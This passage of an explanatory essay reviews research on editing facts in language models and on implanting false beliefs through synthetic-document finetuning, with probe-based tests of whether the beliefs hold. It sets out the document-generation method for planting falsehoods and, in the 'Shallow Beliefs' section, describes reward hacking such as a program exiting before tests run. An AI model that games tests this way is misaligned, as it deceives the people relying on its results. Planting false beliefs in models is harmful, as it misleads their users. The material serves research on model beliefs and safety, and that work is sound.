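Meng and colleagues noted that ROME edits work in one direction. Changing both "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and its reverse takes two edits, much as training a model on the fact that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone doesn't teach it who Mary Stone's husband is. In *OneEdit*, Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024) measured this for facts about American politicians and academics. ROME inserted the new fact in over 99% of cases, but for politicians the reverse held in only 23.5% of cases in GPT-J and 62.3% in Qwen2-7B. For academics, it held in 56.1% and 52.8%, respectively.

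OneEdit looks up the reverse fact in a database and writes it into the model as another edit, which raised all the reverse scores above 90%. The answers agree because an outside program updates both associations, so the improvement isn't evidence of a single record inside the model.

Several edits to one entity can also interfere with one another. Duan, Duan and colleagues (*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, 2025) built a benchmark of 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each. ROME, MEMIT and a related method did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject than when each concerned a different one, because later edits damaged earlier ones. The keys for two edits to the same subject pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1.

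ROME's equation explains why. If one edit changes a basketball player's team and the next changes his citizenship, both use the same key. The second edit sets a new value for that key, and the first edit is lost unless the new value happens to preserve it. The method computes the key from the player's name alone, so this doesn't show that the model itself stores his team and citizenship in one place.

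Repeatedly editing the same fact causes further damage. Zhang and colleagues used ROME to change each fact two or three times, with a new value each time. The model nearly always produced the latest value, but its other answers got worse.

| ROME edits to the same fact | Unrelated facts unchanged, GPT-J | Unrelated facts unchanged, Qwen2-7B | Reverse correct, Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.2% | 98.2% | 52.8–62.3% |
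| Two | 4.0% | 64.1% | 39.2% |
| Three | 0.6% | 48.3% | 26.6% |

Zhang and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues, which found that ROME and MEMIT leave traces of previous values when they change the same fact repeatedly. The falling scores in the table are consistent with this, but general damage to the model would also lower the scores.

Cohen and colleagues analyzed 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME edits. Of these, 20.5% were the original answer, 45% were statements that the answer was unknown or a mystery, and 34.5% were other wrong answers or unrelated text.

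The old value can also return while a model reasons. In an example from *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), researchers had trained a model to answer that Japan's official language is Swedish. When a longer question required this fact, the model recalled it, then wrote that "in reality" the language is Japanese and used that instead. The model evidently had both values available, but it didn't hold them as rival beliefs about the same situation, because it didn't treat the new one as true of the real Japan.

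### Where a fact is and where to change it

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as confirmation that causal tracing had found where the model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing 652 facts in the 28-layer GPT-J and editing each one at several layers. If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds a strong effect.

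They found no such relationship. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice in this model, stronger tracing effects went with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet the edits still worked. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and making the model produce them from a noisy prompt. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

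Their explanation is that an edit can override information from other layers without removing it. Causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, not where a change would have the most effect. They still credit tracing with revealing the importance of the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

This weakens the comparison with a database record. After a successful edit, the old association may still be in the weights, and the edit spreads only to prompts that activate the new value strongly enough.

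### Which consequences an edit should have

A failure to spread counts as incoherence only if it is clear what should have changed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, argue that it often isn't:

1. What follows from an edit depends on which old facts the model keeps. Liu and colleagues call the facts it keeps the deduction anchor.
2. If it keeps none, almost nothing follows except rewordings of the edit.
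3. If it keeps every fact that doesn't directly contradict the edit, those facts can contradict one another once the edit is added.
4. An edit that doesn't specify what to keep therefore has no single right set of consequences.

An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo could mean either that the tower is now in Japan or that Tokyo is now in France. Liu and colleagues found that models became less certain which country a city is in after reading a false statement that the city is near a foreign one. They propose describing an event that explains the change, such as workers moving the tower to Tokyo, which makes clear that Tokyo hasn't moved. In their tests, models were more certain of their answers after reading such descriptions than after reading the bare facts.

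RippleEdits has this problem too. Cohen and colleagues say that Prince's mother should stay the same after the edit. But under one of their example rules for deriving consequences, siblings have the same mother, so Nicholas Carminowe's mother would also be Prince's. Answering "I don't know" when asked who Prince's mother is may be a reasonable response to an impossible family tree.

The objection is much weaker for questions that refer to Prince by another name or a description. Giving him a brother is no reason to doubt that he is Prince Roger Nelson or that he founded Paisley Park Records, so any sensible choice of old facts to keep would include both. Edits can also fail to spread when the new fact is true. In the part of RippleEdits that uses real, recent facts, ROME edits to LLaMA scored 93.6% for other names, 50.0% for descriptions such as "the founder of" and 16.7% for logical consequences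 such as who Nicholas's siblings are. Even when several sets of consequences are acceptable, a model's answers should together fit at least one of them. RippleEdits doesn't test this, because it scores each question separately.

### What a failed alias test shows

An edit made under one of a person's names can fail to carry over to another, even if the original model had a single representation of the fact. Suppose that "Ilse Varga" and "Ilse Brandt" are the same person, and both names activate the same neuron, which adds 4 to the score for "Graz" as her birthplace. An edit made under "Varga" at an earlier layer adds 6 to the score for "Linz". The two names' keys overlap by half at that layer (ρ = 0.5), so the edit adds only 3 under "Brandt". The model now answers "Linz" for Varga and "Graz" for Brandt, a contradiction that the editing method created.

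Conversely, the alias test can succeed even when the model has stored the fact twice. If each name had its own neuron for "Graz" but the names' keys at the edited layer overlapped by 80%, the edit would add 4.8 under "Brandt" and outweigh the old answer there. Success is therefore good evidence that the two names produce similar activations at the edited layer and that later layers respond to what those activations share, but not that the original fact had only one source.

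Comparing editing methods helps separate the model's effect on a score from the method's. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GRACE inserted nearly every new fact but scored 0% when the questions used another expression for the subject. ROME scored between 73% and 91% on the same questions in the same models, so GRACE's failure can't be due to the model treating the two expressions as unrelated. Similarly, AlphaEdit's 100% for other names in *SUIT* suggests that MEMIT's 13.1% is due more to MEMIT than to the model.

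A failed alias test shows that the component the researchers changed doesn't control the answer under both names. This counts against causal consistency for that component, but another component might still control both answers. The case for separate representations is stronger if the model knew the old fact under both names, if several editing methods fail at several layers, and if edits made under the second name also don't change the answer under the first. Training on documents that use both names wouldn't settle the question, because the model could learn the new fact separately for each name.

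## Cakes baked at 450°F: implanting a false fact through training documents

A model that names Prince's new brother after an edit may have learned only to repeat the name. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, try to distinguish belief from such repetition by measuring belief depth, which is how closely an implanted fact behaves like facts the model learned in its original training. Belief depth has three parts: whether the model uses the fact in tasks that depend on it only indirectly, whether the model keeps asserting the fact when it is questioned or argued against, and whether the activations for the fact resemble those for genuine knowledge.

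### Twenty-four false facts

The researchers sorted the facts into four grades by how plausible they should seem to the model. Two of the grades depend on the model's cutoff, the date when its original training data end.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example | What the fact conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
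| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of one event |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | Donald Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing in the training data |

The grades are rough, since the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F counts as egregious, like inverse-cube gravity, even though a careless cook might believe the cake claim. The original model's plausibility ratings, from 1 to 10, poorly predicted which facts training would implant. The probability it gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question was a better predictor, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests.

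Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. This partly answers Liu and colleagues' objection that an edit doesn't specify which other facts to keep. For example, a description of a world with inverse-cube gravity can state whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

### Prompts, edits and documents

Slocum and colleagues compared three methods, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B and with one fact at a time. For prompting, a language model wrote 20 persuasive instructions to put before a conversation, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For editing, they used AlphaEdit, which required them to break each description into single sentences. Sentences short enough for AlphaEdit often lost their context. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment. AlphaEdit's poor results below are therefore partly due to its use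 on a task it wasn't designed for.

The third method, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on generated texts that treat the fact as true:

1. A language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and ideas for each type.
2. It writes 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and revises them to fit the description.
3. The researchers put a fixed tag in front of each document, which the model doesn't learn to predict, and mix in 40,000 ordinary web texts.
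4. They train the model on the mixture as in its original training, by predicting the next token.

Models trained without the tag and the web texts included the implanted fact in answers where it didn't belong. One had been trained on a false story about the approval of a drug for ALS, a disease of the nervous system. When a user asked about careers in healthcare policy, its answer included the drug.

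### Using the fact without being asked about it

In the tests of generality, the researchers never asked for the fact itself. For the cake, the tests included a practical task (writing code for a smart oven), a question about consequences (safety rules in commercial bakeries), and a rough numerical estimate (the budget for bakery equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run). Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers.

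Models given the false fact in a prompt or through training documents usually relied on it in all three kinds of test, although much less in the practical tasks when the fact was egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not rely on it. Events after the cutoff are the least informative, because the original model often already favoured the false version. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so a version in which the event never happened was more plausible.

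A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description did about as well on direct questions as a model trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones. Models may therefore learn many separate associations from varied documents, instead of one fact from which they work out the rest. That can't be the whole explanation, because the documents were all in English and the models gave the false answer just as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

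*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented in 2026, found less generalization. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted a model's attitude on directly related questions, but not its behaviour in practical tasks or its answers to loosely related questions. Attitudes may generalize less easily than facts such as an oven temperature, so the two results don't directly conflict.

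### Doubt, debate and longer reasoning

Prompting did as well as documents on the indirect tests, so generality alone can't distinguish a belief from a temporary assumption. Slocum and colleagues distinguished the two much better by telling models that their recent training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense and first principles. The false answers became much rarer in prompted models but only slightly rarer in document-trained ones. In one example, the prompted model reverted to the correct answer that 59% of Kansas voters had rejected the amendment, while the document-trained model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

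Two further tests showed a similar pattern. In one, the model had to find what was false in a text that contained the implanted fact. In the other, a second model argued against the fact over four turns. Models trained on the documents usually kept to the false fact, and in debates they often defended it with details from the documents. Most of the exceptions involved egregious facts.

The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B and used four methods to make it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None of the methods consistently reduced its belief in those facts, and the model switched between the false and true claims during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still answered 450°F. However, the six facts didn't include inverse-cube gravity, and models may not have been trained to question what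 they take to be true.

Outside evidence had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned the true account, document-trained models often gave up the false one. But the original model was about as easily persuaded by a search that returned the false account, so the result shows how much models defer to search results and is weak evidence of how firmly the trained models held the implanted fact.

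### An ordinary probe and a stricter one

A model could defend a claim in every conversation and still represent it as false. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated things, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant. They then applied the probe to the implanted claim and the original fact. They counted a success when the probe labeled the implanted claim true and the original fact false.

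Both prompting and documents did well on this test, except with the most egregious false facts. Prompted models did well even though they readily dropped the claim when told to doubt it, so the probe must respond at least partly to what a model is assuming at the moment. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a conversation can reverse a truth direction.

The stricter test checks whether any direction separates implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B using the same kind of documents, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on statements about 59 of the 60 facts, with the implanted falsehoods labelled false, and tested it on the one left out. According to Slocum and colleagues, success suggests that the model "knows" the truth, while failure suggests that it genuinely believes the falsehood.

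The probe caught most of the falsehoods, but it missed all the document-implanted events dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it. The model had the least prior knowledge to contradict these events, so the test gives the best evidence of belief where beliefs are easiest to implant.

A probe can use any difference between the two groups of statements to tell them apart, so its success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the implanted fact. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. The first determines whether the model treats a statement as true, and the second reflects how often its training texts called the statement surprising.

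| Statement | Activations | Ordinary probe: first number | Strict probe: first − 2 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine fact | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Genuine falsehood | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Implanted truth | (1, 0.2) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Implanted falsehood | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

The strict probe labels the implanted falsehood false, although later layers would treat it exactly like a genuine fact. Something similar may have happened in the experiment. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder and found that their probe relied partly on features for normal or conventional things. The generated documents also contained far more words for surprise than ordinary web text. The probe also used features for hypothetical situations, which would be more worrying if the model represents the implanted facts as hypothetical.

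The researchers implanted true facts to keep the probe from merely detecting generated documents. When they left these facts out, the probe detected more of the events before the cutoff but still missed some. A miss doesn't prove belief either, because the probe could only detect a linear difference at one layer of a small model.

Researchers have no independent record of the model's beliefs to check these tests against. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers can't assume the training worked, and have to test an implanted belief with essentially the same methods as any other belief.

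### Warnings and pretence

Models can absorb a claim from documents that call it false. Slocum and colleagues labelled every document as synthetic and meant to make models believe something untrue, but this weakened belief only in egregious facts. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the same kind of failure. According to a news report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026), models trained on documents that denied a claim still showed belief in it 88.6% of the time on average. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran was an Olympic sprinter, and the models also expected him to beat a user who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds. Corrections that named the real winner lowered belief across the six claims to 39.9%.

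The claim about Sheeran survived even though it is hardly plausible, which seems to conflict with the finding that warnings weaken belief in egregious facts. A partial replication, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), used the documents from *Negation Neglect* to implant six false facts in Qwen3-14B. Belief levelled off after about a third of the training. But the replication didn't reproduce the original scores for the claim that Brennan Holloway is a dentist, so success varies from fact to fact even with the same materials.

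An instruction to pretend has a different effect from a warning. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that each began with an instruction to pretend the false fact was true. When that instruction was removed, the model no longer asserted the fact. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but didn't change its ordinary answers.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, deleted such instructions before training, so that the model saw only questions and false answers. They used 12 facts about current events and produced the answers in two ways. In one version, the model that wrote them had orders to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. In the other, it had a coherent description of a world where the outcome was real. After training on either version, Qwen3.6-27B stated the false outcome. A truth probe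 gave different results, which the researchers expressed as

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / standard deviation on unrelated prompts

A positive value means that the probe still scores the true fact as truer than the false one. After training on answers from the coherent world, most values were negative. The other version more often produced positive values, so a model can give the same false answer with or without representing it as true.

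The more the true fact survived, according to the probe, the more often the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The model's answers about the fact itself did not predict this. The probe's correlation was 0.96 on one of two sets of questions, excluding an outlier fact about Pluto. A dozen facts is a small sample, and surviving belief may not cause the malicious answers, but a probe that detected only the documents' wording would be unlikely to predict how often they occur.

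### Whether the belief guides later learning

Someone who believes a claim also uses it to interpret new experiences. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used this as a further test of belief. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. In tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, the trained model described reward hacking as acceptable, including when challenged.

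Next, they trained it on coding problems that reward such tricks. Models that learn to cheat this way often become malicious in general. Telling the model in a training prompt that the cheating was acceptable prevented this, but training it on the documents did not. Models trained on the documents ended with misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had seen neither the documents nor the prompt.

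Documents could shape later learning when they added a new association. A model trained on documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences reasoned more in that way once it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add associations more easily than they can override old ones. The main belief they studied is a value judgement, and they tested one model in one training environment, so the result may not hold for facts about a person or an event.

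### A model with two laws of gravity

Gravity follows an inverse-square law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², so doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to a quarter. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents saying that Newton discovered an inverse-cube law, F = Gm₁m₂/r³, which would cut the force to an eighth. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, the model identified the law as false.

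The two answers meet part of the earlier definition of a contradiction, because both concern gravity in the real world and the two laws exclude each other. It is less clear whether the same believer holds both. In the critique test, a model answers a question, criticises its answer and answers again in the same conversation. Someone who attributes beliefs to conversations could say that the belief changed during the conversation. But the model's weights stay the same, so the next conversation starts with the false law again. Anyone who attributes beliefs to the trained model therefore has to account for both laws at once.

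To help decide whether both states are belief-like, researchers could ask how much longer a planet's year would be if the planet orbited four times as far from its star. With a force proportional to 1/rⁿ, the year's length on a circular orbit grows as r^((n+1)/2). The year would be 8 times as long under the true law (n = 2) and 16 times as long under the false one (n = 3).

| Reading | Answer in an ordinary problem | Answer after criticising the text |
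|---|---|---|
| Two fragments of belief | 16, and related answers agree | 8, and related answers agree |
| Belief in the true law, plus a trained habit | 16 if the question resembles the documents, otherwise 8 | 8 |
| Belief in the false law, plus compliance | 16 | 16 |
| Uncertainty between the laws | Sometimes 16, sometimes 8 | Mostly 8 |

Compliance is the least likely of the four explanations. The same request for criticism usually didn't lead models to reject more plausible falsehoods, so the request alone doesn't make a model reject whatever it reads. When the implanted falsehood was egregious, the model's new answer to the original question also tended to move towards the truth.

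Uncertainty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Suppose the model gives the false law a probability of 70%, and treats a request to find errors as four times as likely if the law is false as if it is true. The request then lowers the probability to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 4) ≈ 37%. A model with a single, reasonable degree of belief would therefore use the law in a problem and reject it in a critique. Repeated answers to each prompt would test this, but the published results are averages, and the example conversations for the critique test are about the Kansas vote rather than the law.

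Two results support the reading that the false law is a trained habit. The probes were least likely to label egregious falsehoods true, and models rarely chose the egregious version when they saw the true and false accounts side by side. The estimates about distant planets show that the habit would have to be broad, but a model told to pretend also applies a false fact broadly. One experiment separated pretence from document training by making a wrong answer cause harm. The pretending model then often dropped the false fact, while the document-trained model kept it. This difference appeared for subtle facts and events before the cutoff, but not for egregious facts such as inverse-cube gravity.

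The inverse-square law survived the training, since the model could still use it to find the error. The false law affects enough different answers that it could plausibly be a second belief. To establish that it is one, researchers would have to show that the model also applies it to problems unlike any in the documents, and is confident of it each time.
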